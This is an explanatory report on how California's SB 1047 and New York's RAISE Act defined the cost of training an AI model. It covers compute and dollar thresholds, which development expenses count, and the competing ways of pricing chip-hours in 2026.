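# What Counts as the Cost of Training an AI Model in Law

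## How a model is built and why laws put a price on it

Some laws and bills on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) apply only to large developers, and several of them measure size by what a developer spent on training a model. Training means adjusting the billions of numbers inside a model, called weights, until it predicts text or carries out tasks well. The threshold was $100 million in both California's SB 1047, which the state's governor vetoed in 2024, and an early version of New York's RAISE Act, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of such rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. To apply a threshold like this, someone has to decide which expenses count toward it.

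A hypothetical company pays $20 million for the run that produces its new model. Before that run, it spent $65 million on computing power for experiments, failed attempts and unreleased versions, $25 million on data and on people to judge the model's answers, and $40 million on paying its researchers. It also started from a model that another firm had built for $50 million and put online for free. Whether the company has spent over $100 million on training depends on which of these costs count. The total is $20 million if only the final run counts, and $200 million if everything does, including the other firm's spending.

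The proportions are realistic. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of three companies' spending on computing for research and development went to the final training runs of released models. The share was 9.6% of about $5 billion at OpenAI in 2024. It was 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai and 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their totals when they went public. MiniMax's final runs therefore cost roughly $32 million, so whether a law counts only those runs or all research and development computing could determine whether the company exceeds a $100 million threshold.

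The MiniMax comparison is rough, though. Its figures cover a year's work on several models, and a law about single models would somehow have to divide them among those models. Denain and Wu also had to estimate the cost of the final runs from outside the company, and their estimate for one video model, Hailuo 02, ranged from $5 million to $51 million.

### From raw data to a released model

Developers begin by collecting enormous amounts of text, images and code, mostly from public sources, which they then filter and sort. They also license or commission some material, and have existing models generate training data, known as synthetic data. Licensing data takes money but no computing, while the main expense of synthetic data is computing.

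Before starting a large run, researchers train smaller models to find out which ideas work. Some of these runs crash or give poor results, and some produce complete models that the company never releases. The company pays for chip time and for the people who design the experiments and interpret the results. Experiments continue after the next stage begins, which makes it hard to say which model a given experiment was for.

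The next stage is pretraining, a long run in which the model acquires general knowledge from a large and varied dataset. The result is a base model, which the same developer or another can train further. Chip time makes up most of the cost, and specialists measure it in two ways that are easy to confuse.

The word "compute" covers two units, operations and chip-hours. An operation is a single arithmetic step by a chip, such as a multiplication. Technical writing and many laws call it a FLOP, for floating-point operation, and a common legal threshold is 10^26 of them, a one followed by 26 zeros. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, likens the count of operations to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to its speed. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, and it is what a developer rents. A chip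 that sits idle between experiments costs as much per hour as a busy one, so a developer can run up chip-hours without performing many operations. Denain and Wu warn that their percentages are shares of spending, and that experiments' share of the operations could be smaller because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

A base model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers improve it by fine-tuning, which is training on additional data, often chosen for a particular skill. Many also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever earned a good score. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this stage teaches the company's models, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and behave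 helpfully and honestly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats everything after pretraining as far less compute-intensive. Even so, each operation in reinforcement learning tends to cost more, because the model spends much of the time generating attempts, and Denain and Wu assume that chips run at a lower share of their peak speed during generation.

Developers also pay employees or contractors for human feedback, which includes comparing the model's answers, correcting its mistakes and writing examples of good answers. This work requires almost no computing, so a count of operations misses most of its cost.

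Developers test the model throughout development, and most intensively before release. Testing takes computing time and staff time, and sometimes involves fees for outside experts. It is also hard to separate from building, because developers often train a version, test it and train it again, or train several versions and keep the best. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) would count that cycle as part of development. It would exempt work that serves only to reduce risks to society, such as tests for national security dangers, on the grounds that being careful should not bring a developer closer to a legal threshold.

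After release, the model answers users' requests, which engineers call inference. For a popular model, inference can eventually use far more computing than training did. It is a cost of running the model rather than building it, but a company's total computing bill includes both.

Not every developer goes through all these stages. Some start by fine-tuning an open-weight model, which anyone can download because its developer has published the weights. Others use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Either way, the developer of the new model can spend little because somebody already paid to train the earlier one. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose Chinese developer reported direct costs of under $6 million. They say the model relied heavily on distillation from a stronger DeepSeek model, and that the reported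 figure left out the cost of training that model.

### Why legislators use size at all

Legislators worried about dangerous models can use size as a substitute for danger. They cannot measure danger before a model exists, and tests on a finished model can miss abilities. The case for using size rests first on what researchers call scaling laws. As developers increase computing power, data and the number of weights together, a model's errors in predicting unfamiliar text fall along a fairly smooth curve.

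Practical abilities also improve, but less evenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test before results climbed well above chance at around 2×10^22 operations. Some researchers reply that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. The dispute may not matter much to a regulator, because an ability that seems to appear suddenly, whatever the cause, is a reason to look closely at any model larger than those already studied.

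A developer also knows the approximate size of a large training run in advance, because it has to plan its budget and reserve chips, so a law can require precautions before the model exists. Afterwards, an outsider can check the developer's statement against invoices and hardware records. A judgment that a model is "highly capable" would be much harder to audit. Casper and colleagues, following earlier work by Heim and Koessler, say that advance knowledge and later checking make cost and compute attractive measures.

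A high threshold also spares small firms and university laboratories, which cannot afford the largest runs. Much of the political argument is about whether a given threshold does this. On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his reasoning that rich laboratories can absorb compliance costs more easily than their smaller rivals. Sacks objected to the height of the threshold, but a broad definition of cost could have a similar effect even if the threshold stayed the same, because more developers would reach it.

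Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for operations and money, either of which would bring a developer under the law. With only one threshold, a developer could shift its spending towards inputs that the threshold doesn't measure. For example, it can use machine-generated data, which is cheap but takes a lot of computing, or data written by people, which is expensive but takes none. Money is also sometimes the only thing an auditor can see. A company that buys answers from another firm's model has the bill, but may not know how many operations produced the answers. SB 1047, by contrast, covered a new model only if it exceeded both thresholds, so adding a price narrowed the bill's reach.

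A threshold set in dollars, unlike one set in computing operations, loosens over time because chips improve and a dollar buys more computing each year. Unless someone revises the threshold, larger and larger models will fall below it.

The main reason to doubt both measures is that they are proxies for risk, so they can cover safe models and miss dangerous ones. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the expensive ones the bill targeted. This becomes more likely as methods improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that improvements in algorithms have the same effect as doubling the computing budget about every nine months. If that pace held for three years, a developer could match today's result with a sixteenth of the operations.

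Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relays a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there rightly points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. But if models at or near the frontier can stay under 10^26, a threshold at that level will miss some of the systems its drafters presumably meant to cover.

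Size is still useful. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues for treating a threshold as a filter that selects models for closer examination, not as a measure of how dangerous they are. A filter can tolerate some mismatch between size and danger, but it works less well when two developers do the same work and report different totals.

### From the final run to the whole company

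The competing definitions of training cost can be ordered from narrowest to broadest, with each including all the expenses in the previous one and adding another. For the invented company, the total passes $100 million under the third definition.

| What counts | Amount added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run only | $20 million | $20 million |
| All development compute | $65 million | $85 million |
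| Data and human feedback | $25 million | $110 million |
| Researchers' pay | $40 million | $150 million |
| Base model built by another firm | $50 million | $200 million |

The final training run is the run, or set of linked runs, that produces the released model. This definition is the narrowest and probably the easiest to check, but usage still varies. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found no agreed standard and reports that estimates of "training compute" typically cover only the last pretraining run. Denain and Wu also include the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow.

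Development compute is all the compute used to develop a model, including experiments, failed runs and discarded versions. Casper and colleagues favour this broad count because a narrow one encourages developers to move work into exempt categories. The broad count is difficult to apply when the same work serves several models. If an experiment improves three later models, there must be a rule for dividing its compute among them, and Casper and colleagues concede that some ambiguity will remain.

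Data and human feedback shape a model as surely as chips do but barely affect a count of operations, so including their cost captures inputs that such a count largely misses. Including researchers' pay is more contentious. Their work is necessary to a model, yet Casper and colleagues exclude human labour, along with hardware purchases, from their definition of development. Without pay, the invented company's total is still $110 million. If its data had cost $10 million instead of $25 million, whether it crossed the threshold would depend on whether salaries counted.

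The base model raises a different problem, because the company never paid for it. Counting the $50 million would reflect what it took to create the finished system, but it would also make the company account for a sum that it did not spend and may be unable to discover. Casper and colleagues would exempt resources that a developer obtains free from others, with a possible exception for anything the same developer released shortly before. Without that exception, a company could publish a half-finished model, download it and restart the count from zero.

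Development expenditure is what a company spends on building AI over a period, across all its models, so it does not measure the cost of any single model. Calculating it still requires separating the cost of building AI from the cost of selling it, but no one has to assign each experiment to a model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, puts Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, of which $4.1 billion went on training models. Both numbers come from press reports, and the total rests on a projection made near the end of the year. Some laws use a company's revenue instead of development expenditure, as California's SB 53 does alongside a count of operations.

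These sums change quickly. Josh You calculates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Most of its new models in 2026 stayed below 10^26 operations, so a company-wide measure would cover a developer that a per-model threshold could largely miss. But a company with a very large budget may also release a small, harmless model, and a test based on total spending cannot distinguish that model from the company's most powerful one.

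## How SB 1047 and the RAISE Act defined cost

SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act each set a $100 million threshold for a single model, and both counted only the price of compute, not salaries or data purchases. But supporters, opponents and journalists often described the threshold as though all spending on a model counted.

### California's $100 million condition

The final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), defined a newly trained model as a "covered model" if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the cost of that computing power exceeded $100 million. The bill left the calculation to the developer, which had to "reasonably" assess the cost using "the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training".

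Cloud compute is computing that one company rents from another, so a developer that owned its chips would have ignored what it paid for them and estimated what the same computing would have cost to rent. Using an average price also removed the effect of any private discount. Fixing the price at the start of training suited the rest of the bill, because many of its duties began before training did. Before starting a large run, a developer needed cybersecurity protections, a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down, so it had to forecast the number of operations and price them in advance.

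The California Legislature added the dollar condition to SB 1047 in its amendments of 5 June 2024. Before then, the bill covered a model if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, or if its developer used enough computing power to expect performance at least as good as that of a 2024 model trained with that many. The amendments deleted the performance clause and required a model to meet both the operations test and the new price test. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, presented the change as a protection for small companies. "I want this to be light touch," he said in Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*.

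In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that requiring both 10^26 operations and a cost of $100 million made the operations test almost irrelevant. He cited a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, or $110 million on rented Nvidia A100s, an older chip. At the lower price, a developer would have needed about 1.4×10^26 operations to reach $100 million, and more as computing got cheaper. Mowshowitz conceded that the change might matter little in practice, since he expected the biggest models would soon cost far more than $100 million.

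In hindsight, the deleted performance clause looks like the bigger loss. Unless the state had lowered the threshold of 10^26 operations, the amended bill would not have covered most of Anthropic's 2026 models, whatever they cost, because they stayed below it. The deleted clause would probably have covered many of them, because developers now get far more performance from each operation than they did in 2024.

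Lawmakers gave regulators a way to lower that figure. In its June analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) said nobody yet knew how much computation made a model dangerous. Better data and designs might make a model trained with 10^25 operations dangerous, or models trained with 10^26 might turn out to be harmless and leave the state office overseeing them with too much work. The committee therefore proposed letting regulators revise the operations thresholds from 2027. The final bill gave that power to the state's Government Operations Agency, subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models.

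Only the legislature, not the agency, could change the dollar figures. The committee cited this to reassure critics that a new model costing less than $100 million to train would stay outside the law, however far regulators lowered the operations threshold. It also acknowledged that the legislature might have to pass another bill if the cost of a 10^26-operation run fell below $100 million and such models proved dangerous.

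The dollar threshold had one automatic adjustment, which would have tied it to California's consumer price index each year from January 2026, rounded to the nearest $100. Inflation of 3% would have raised it to $103 million after a year. But consumer prices have little to do with the price of computing, so the threshold could have risen while each dollar bought more operations.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, so no developer ever had to do the calculation.

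### New York's "compute cost"

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) borrowed much of SB 1047's language on cost. The version that passed in June 2025 introduced the term "compute cost", defined as the cost incurred to pay for "compute used in the final training run of a model". Developers had to calculate it from "the average published market prices of cloud compute in the United States" at the start of training. As under SB 1047, the person doing the training made this assessment, and it had to be reasonable.

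The New York State Legislature's bill had a broader definition when it was introduced in March. It counted compute "used in training a model", without mentioning a final run, and referred to market prices without requiring that they be published. According to the bill tracker Open States, the Senate printed amended versions on 3 and 9 June, and on 12 June it passed the second, which had the narrower wording.

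| | SB 1047, final text | RAISE Act, March 2025 | RAISE Act, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute counted | Computing power used to train the model | Compute used in training the model | Compute used in the final training run |
| Price | Average market prices of cloud compute | The same, in the United States | Average published prices, in the United States |
| Date of the price | Start of training | Start of training | Start of training |
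| Who assesses it | The developer | The person doing the training | The person doing the training |
| Inflation adjustment | Yearly from 2026 | None | None |

The words "final training run" excluded most of what a large developer spends on computing. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs account for roughly 10% to 23% of spending on research and development computing. At those shares, a company whose only final run of the year cost $100 million would have spent between $440 million and $1 billion on such computing in total.

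The RAISE Act used the $100 million figure in two definitions. A "frontier model" needed more than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million. A "large developer" had to have trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in compute costs "in aggregate in training frontier models". Only large developers had duties under the Act.

The aggregate test would not have covered companies that spread their spending over many smaller models, because it counted only money spent on frontier models. A company that trained ten models, each with a final run costing $60 million, would have spent $600 million on final runs and still had no duties, because none of the ten was a frontier model. A company with a single $101 million frontier model met both tests. The aggregate figure made a difference only for developers whose frontier models were all distilled from larger ones,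 since those models qualified at $5 million each.

The RAISE Act's definition of a frontier model also contained a mismatch. The legislature limited the dollar test to the final run but not the operations test, which referred only to a model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations. A developer could plausibly have counted more runs for the operations test than for the dollar test. SB 1047 avoided this because its dollar test priced the same computing power that its operations test counted.

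### What the price left out

SB 1047 and the RAISE Act excluded salaries and data without saying so, because they priced training at the rate cloud companies charge for an hour on a chip. No such rate exists for a researcher's pay or a licence to a newspaper's archive. The cloud price covers the provider's own electricity, buildings and staff, but not the developer's other expenses.

California's drafting history supports this reading. Before June 2024, SB 1047 capped the fine for a first violation at 10% of the cost of developing the model, "excluding labor cost". That cost presumably included data purchases. The June amendments instead based the fine on the cloud price of the compute used in training. The drafters therefore dropped a broader formula, although they had used it only for penalties. Mowshowitz welcomed the change because a market price is harder to manipulate than a company's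 own accounts. The committee's analysis two weeks later still described the fine in the old terms.

The invented company from the previous section had spent $150 million of its own money, including data and salaries, but it was outside both laws because of how they defined cost. Under the June version of the RAISE Act, its model cost $20 million, the price of the final run. Under SB 1047, the figure would have been $20 million, or at most $85 million if a court treated every experiment as part of the model's training.

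Someone who knew only the public descriptions would probably have concluded the opposite. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, an explainer from the bill's supporters, described the models as ones that "cost in excess of $100 million". TechRepublic's *New York's RAISE Act* (2025) described a law for developers "spending more than $100 million on training". An automated summary on the legislative tracking site BillTrack50 made more serious errors. It defined a frontier model as one trained with over 10^26 operations "or costing more than $100 million to develop", which turned two requirements into alternatives and replaced the price of compute with the whole cost of development.

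A footnote by the AI Alliance, an industry and research group, slightly misstated the test for a single model as over $100 million in "aggregate compute costs". The Act used "aggregate" only for the developer's total across its frontier models. Applied to one model, the word suggests adding up all the runs that led to it, which the definition ruled out.

These mistakes all make the laws sound broader than they were. They make no practical difference to a company whose final runs cost several hundred million dollars, but they could have alarmed firms with large budgets and modest training runs, and they shaped the argument over SB 1047. In August 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener that even early-stage AI startups "have training costs that routinely exceed this threshold". It reasoned that computing power and data require a lot of capital, and noted that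 several companies it had funded had raised well over $100 million to pay for training.

That argument misreads the bill. The threshold counted the cost of computing for a single model, not data costs or money raised from investors. A startup could raise $300 million, spend it over three years on staff, data, experiments and four models, and never come near the threshold. But Wiener had invited the confusion. The letter quotes his assurance that the bill covered only models that "cost over $100 million to train", with no mention of compute. The firm had a stronger argument about fine-tuned models, for which the July text set no dollar minimum. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that Wiener's August amendments added a minimum of $10 million.

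### What the wording left open

The RAISE Act did not define "final training run", and specialists use the term in different ways, so it is unclear which compute counts. A developer might spend $85 million on compute for pretraining and then $30 million on compute for reinforcement learning before it releases the model. The compute cost is $85 million if the final run means only pretraining, in which case the developer has no duties, but $115 million if it means the whole linked sequence that produced the released model.

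The second reading seems better to me than it would to a developer's lawyer.

Reinforcement learning adjusts the same weights as pretraining, and nobody releases the model without it, which favors counting it as training. But the RAISE Act's wording would have supported either counting it or excluding it. SB 1047 referred to computing power used to train the model, which more naturally covers both stages. Even so, a developer could have argued that reinforcement learning came after training, because the bill separately defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of "a trained covered model", which implies that training ends before fine-tuning begins.

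The price is also uncertain because cloud companies charge different rates for different chips, and less per hour to customers who commit for a year than to those who rent by the day. Neither legislature specified which rates to average or whether to give large providers more weight than small ones. New York's word "published" did exclude confidential contracts. Since big customers usually negotiate discounts, using published prices would tend to produce a higher figure and bring slightly more models under the law.

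In *RTFB*, his reading of the RAISE Act, Mowshowitz called the definition of compute cost "as clear and generous as one could hope". That is fair for a developer far from the threshold but less convincing for one near it, because the cost of the same computation depends on the chip. An estimate he had cited a year earlier put 10^26 operations at $70 million on one chip and $110 million on another.

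Both legislatures based cost on cloud prices at the start of training, but development can go on for months, with pauses between stages. If prices fall between pretraining and reinforcement learning, the wording suggests that the earlier price applies to both. For fines, SB 1047 instead used prices "at the time of training" and did not mention the developer's own assessment. A court could therefore have accepted the developer's figure when deciding whether the law applied and then used a different one to set the fine.

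Neither text explained "reasonably," though the answers to all these questions depended on it. A court would probably have asked whether a careful developer could have reached the same figure with the information available at the time. Under that standard, two companies with identical runs could defend different totals, one above $100 million and one below. Mowshowitz had little sympathy for a company that close to the threshold, because it could leave itself a margin.

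Earlier drafts of both bills did more to help the state determine training costs. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 told a new state office to issue guidance on how to determine whether a model was covered. The final version required a state agency to update the operations thresholds, but not to explain how to calculate the cost of a training run. The March version of New York's RAISE Act required large developers to report their total compute cost to the attorney general every year, and set fines as a percentage of that cost. By June, the bill no longer included the reporting duty, so the state would not have routinely received the figure on which the law's coverage depended. The maximum fines had also become fixed sums of $10 million and $30 million.

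### New York drops the cost test

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 with the compute-cost test still in it. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) told clients that month that her agreement with legislators would reportedly lead to amendments replacing the test. Senator Andrew Gounardes, the Act's Senate sponsor, introduced the amendments on 8 January 2026.

With these amendments, the New York State Legislature (2026) repealed the original article and replaced it with one that does not use the term "compute cost". A frontier model is now a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of training cost. A "large frontier developer" is one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. California's SB 53 uses the same revenue threshold, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act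 to Align More Closely with California* notes that this may make it easier for large developers to comply in both states. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) treats the two laws' scopes as identical apart from a few extra qualifiers in New York's.

Morrison Foerster describes the change as narrowing the group of large developers, but it also extended some duties to companies the original Act didn't cover. A company whose 10^26-operation run cost $70 million had no duties under the original Act. It is now a frontier developer regardless of revenue, and must publish basic information about its model and report critical safety incidents. Heavier duties, such as publishing a full framework for managing catastrophic risks, apply only above $500 million in revenue.

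The new article also settles part of the question about runs. The count of operations includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. The company that spent $85 million on pretraining and $30 million on reinforcement learning would now have to count the operations in both stages instead of the dollars. Developers in New York no longer have to price their computing, but they may still disagree about how much of it counts because the legislature did not mention experiments or abandoned runs.

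## Turning computing power into dollars

SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act each paired a count of operations with a price, so a developer near the threshold would have had to convert one into the other. The formula is short:

cost = operations / (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The part in brackets is the number of operations one chip completes in an hour. The peak is the speed the manufacturer advertises, and 3,600 is the seconds in an hour. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of a run waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the research group's database of models, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs.

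The server version of the Nvidia H100, a common training chip, performs up to 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, which stores each number in 16 binary digits. At 40% utilisation, a training run of 10^26 operations on these chips needs about 70 million chip-hours. That costs $105 million at $1.50 per chip-hour and $211 million at $3.

The same chip is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise. If utilisation stays at 40%, the cost halves, to $53 million or $105 million. Nvidia also sells the H100 as a slower plug-in card, which raises the 8-bit cost to $69 million or $138 million.

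| 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation | Peak per second | Chip-hours | Cost at $1.50 | Cost at $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server version, 16-bit | 9.89 × 10^14 | 70 million | $105 million | $211 million |
| H100 plug-in card, 8-bit | 1.513 × 10^15 | 46 million | $69 million | $138 million |
| H100 server version, 8-bit | 1.979 × 10^15 | 35 million | $53 million | $105 million |

SB 1047 and the RAISE Act both gave an 8-bit operation the same weight as a 16-bit one, and Epoch AI does the same in its database. A developer could therefore bring the cost below $100 million by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit operations, without reducing the number of operations. In practice the saving is smaller than the table suggests, because some calculations need more than 8 bits and utilisation tends to fall when memory and networks don't speed up along with the arithmetic.

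Utilisation matters about as much as the number format. At $1.50 an hour, the 16-bit run costs $140 million at 30% utilisation and $84 million at 50%, so good engineering alone could keep the law from covering a developer. Utilisation also makes forecasting risky. A developer that plans for 45% would predict a cost of $94 million, but the run would cost $120 million if it achieved only 35%. Under SB 1047 the forecast came first, so a dispute would probably have depended on whether 45% was a reasonable guess.

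*Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), lists as one advantage of counting operations that the count also tracks how much money a developer needs. This is broadly right, since 10^26 operations are expensive for any developer. But the costs in the table differ by a factor of four for the same number of operations, so the two measures can easily give different results for a model near the threshold.

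### Three ways to price a run

A developer can measure its chip-hours, but the cost of each hour is much less obvious, especially if the developer owns the chips. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) compared three methods of estimating training costs, which have become the usual starting point for outsiders' estimates.

The simplest method is to multiply chip-hours by a rental price. Cottier and colleagues looked up what the developer's most likely cloud provider charged for the type of chip used, around the time of the training run. They used the rate for a three-year commitment because quotes they requested from cloud companies showed that large customers can pay much less than the list price.

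The second method estimates what the training run costs a developer that owns its hardware. It starts with the purchase price of a chip, plus a share of the server and network costs, and assumes this value falls by about 28% a year as better chips come out. The cost of the run is the value the chips lose during it, plus the cost of electricity.

Suppose a chip costs $40,000, including its share of everything else, and electricity costs 10 cents per chip-hour. Under the formula that Cottier and colleagues use, a new chip loses $1.47 of value per hour and a year-old chip loses $1.07. The 16-bit run of 10^26 operations then costs $110 million on new chips and $82 million on year-old ones, so a developer could stay under a $100 million threshold by using the older chips.

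The third method counts all of a model's development compute and the pay of research staff. It needs far more information, and Cottier and colleagues applied it to only four models.

For OpenAI's GPT-4, one of the four models, the second method put the cost of the final training run at $40 million. Including the hardware used throughout development, but not staff or electricity, raised the figure to $90 million. Buying the chips and servers outright would have cost about $800 million, which is much higher because the run used up only a small part of their useful life. A law that referred only to the "cost of compute" could mean any of these amounts.

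### Why renting looks twice as expensive

For a model's final training run, rental prices gave cost estimates about twice as high, on average, as the ownership method. Rental prices have to cover the cloud company's idle chips and its profit. Large developers avoid some of these costs by owning chips or negotiating private deals, so Cottier and colleagues expect public rental prices to overstate what those developers pay.

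Part of the gap, though, arises because the ownership method omits the data centre building, the people who maintain it and the interest on any loan used to buy the chips. A developer with its own data centre pays for all of these, so the real advantage of owning is probably less than twofold.

Cottier and colleagues could check their methods against only two models with independent cost figures, and the results were mixed. For BLOOM, built by an international research project, the project's budget and energy use imply that the final run cost about $1.2 million. The ownership method gave $0.8 million and the rental method $2 million. For Meta's OPT-175B, the training log implies a cost of $1.98 million. The rental method came closer this time, giving $1.5 million, while the ownership method gave $0.7 million. Both runs were tiny by 2026 standards, so they provide little evidence of how accurate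 the methods are for a $100 million model.

Cottier and colleagues recommend the ownership method for studying frontier models. A legislature has reasons to choose a different method, mainly because ownership cost depends on an accounting choice. If a developer spreads the chip's $40,000 price evenly over four years, the chip costs $1.14 an hour, and a run of 70 million chip-hours costs $80 million before electricity. Over six years, the same run costs $53 million. Both schedules are defensible, and the developer would choose which to use.

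No one knows in advance how fast a chip will lose value. According to *The Great GPU Shortage*, a report by SemiAnalysis, which surveys the chip-rental market, financial analysts used to criticise cloud companies for assuming that chips would last six years. Then demand surged, and by early 2026 some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years before. Cottier and colleagues' formula would have put a three-year-old chip at 38% of its original value.

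To calculate cost from rental prices, a regulator needs only the type of chip, the number of hours and a published rate. Two developers with identical training runs get the same cost even if one owns its data centre. But rental prices include a profit margin that an owner never paid, so the law covers somewhat more developers than actual spending would justify. A legislature that dislikes this can raise the threshold to compensate.

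### What an hour cost in 2026

A rental rule relies on a market price, but in 2026 the H100 had several. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), as updated in October 2026, lists hourly rates from $1.49 on the marketplace Vast.ai to $6.98 on Microsoft's Azure. Amazon charged $5.97 for prepaid capacity.

Average prices also depend on how they are measured. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares two measures from mid-October. An index of actual transactions with specialised cloud companies stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate across 36 listings was $3.53. The 8-bit run of 10^26 operations would cost $96 million at the first rate and $124 million at the second.

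SemiAnalysis explains why advertised rates can be misleading. Most rentals by value are under privately negotiated contracts of at least six months. Providers change their posted prices only occasionally, often after contract prices have changed. By February 2026, chips available without a long commitment had sold out, so some posted rates were for chips that customers could not rent.

SemiAnalysis surveys over 100 buyers and sellers each month to measure the contract market. Its price for a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The firm also publishes a broader index. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes it as a weighted average of hourly prices from many providers, combined with the survey data. That index fell from $2.84 to $2.80 over the same five months. The two measures of the H100's price moved in opposite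 directions, and a developer could have cited either as the market price.

| H100 price | Per hour | 10^26 operations, 16-bit | 10^26 operations, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | $119 million | $60 million |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $165 million | $82 million |
| Composite index, March 2026 | $2.80 | $197 million | $98 million |
| Transactions, October 2026 | $2.74 | $192 million | $96 million |
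| Advertised median, October 2026 | $3.53 | $248 million | $124 million |
| Amazon prepaid capacity, October 2026 | $5.97 | $419 million | $209 million |

The figures for newer chips are further apart. SemiAnalysis listed Nvidia's B200 at $3.68 an hour in a table for April 2026. On 28 November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200's "implied" rental price at $9.52. Prices may have risen a lot in between, but a gap that large probably also reflects different methods.

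The exchange operator CME Group planned to launch futures on H100 and B200 rental prices on 5 October, which would have given computing power its first public reference price, according to Dina's *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* (2026). The contracts would follow indices from the data company Silicon Data. Its chief executive, Carmen Li, said that two companies could pay very different prices for identical computing and could not tell which got the better deal, according to *AI算力开启金融化时代* (2026) by the Chinese news agency 财联社.

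The launch was delayed. The Information's *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* reported that CME would not have approval in time from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets. Srinivasan (2026) reported in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* that by late October the regulator had received over 100 responses to a set of questions about such contracts, and that exchanges were still preparing to launch them.

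In its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), the CFTC takes the preliminary view that compute prices form mainly in "opaque bilateral transactions". It asks whether any public price series is reliable enough to settle a contract. It also notes that some series rely on rates that cloud companies post themselves, and asks what would stop a company from shifting an index by changing its posted rate. The "average published market prices" in New York's RAISE Act had the same weakness. Google, Microsoft and Amazon post cloud prices and also train models, so they would have helped to set the price that the law applied to them.

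A law can use a rougher price than a futures market can, because in a futures market each cent of difference changes how much traders owe each other. A state agency could publish an hourly rate for each common chip every quarter and tell developers to use it. The rate would be somewhat arbitrary, but every developer would use the same one.

### Owners, credits and investors

Many of the largest users of AI chips never receive a rental bill. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. They rent some of it to other developers and use some themselves. If a law counted only payments to outside suppliers, a company training on its own chips could report a compute cost close to zero. If it counted the full purchase price, a company with an $800 million cluster would exceed $100 million the first time it trained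 even a small model. Valuing the computing power at its rental price avoids both results.

Cloud credits, which providers give to startups and researchers, raise a similar problem. A startup might use $110 million of computing at market prices, pay for $30 million of it in cash and cover the rest with free credits. Under SB 1047, the cost was the price of the computing power itself, so the credits would have made no difference. The RAISE Act was less clear, but $110 million is the better reading. The startup could argue that it had incurred only $30 million, because the Act defined compute cost as a cost "incurred to pay for" compute. But the Act also required developers to calculate the cost from market prices, which would have been pointless if only the amount paid counted.

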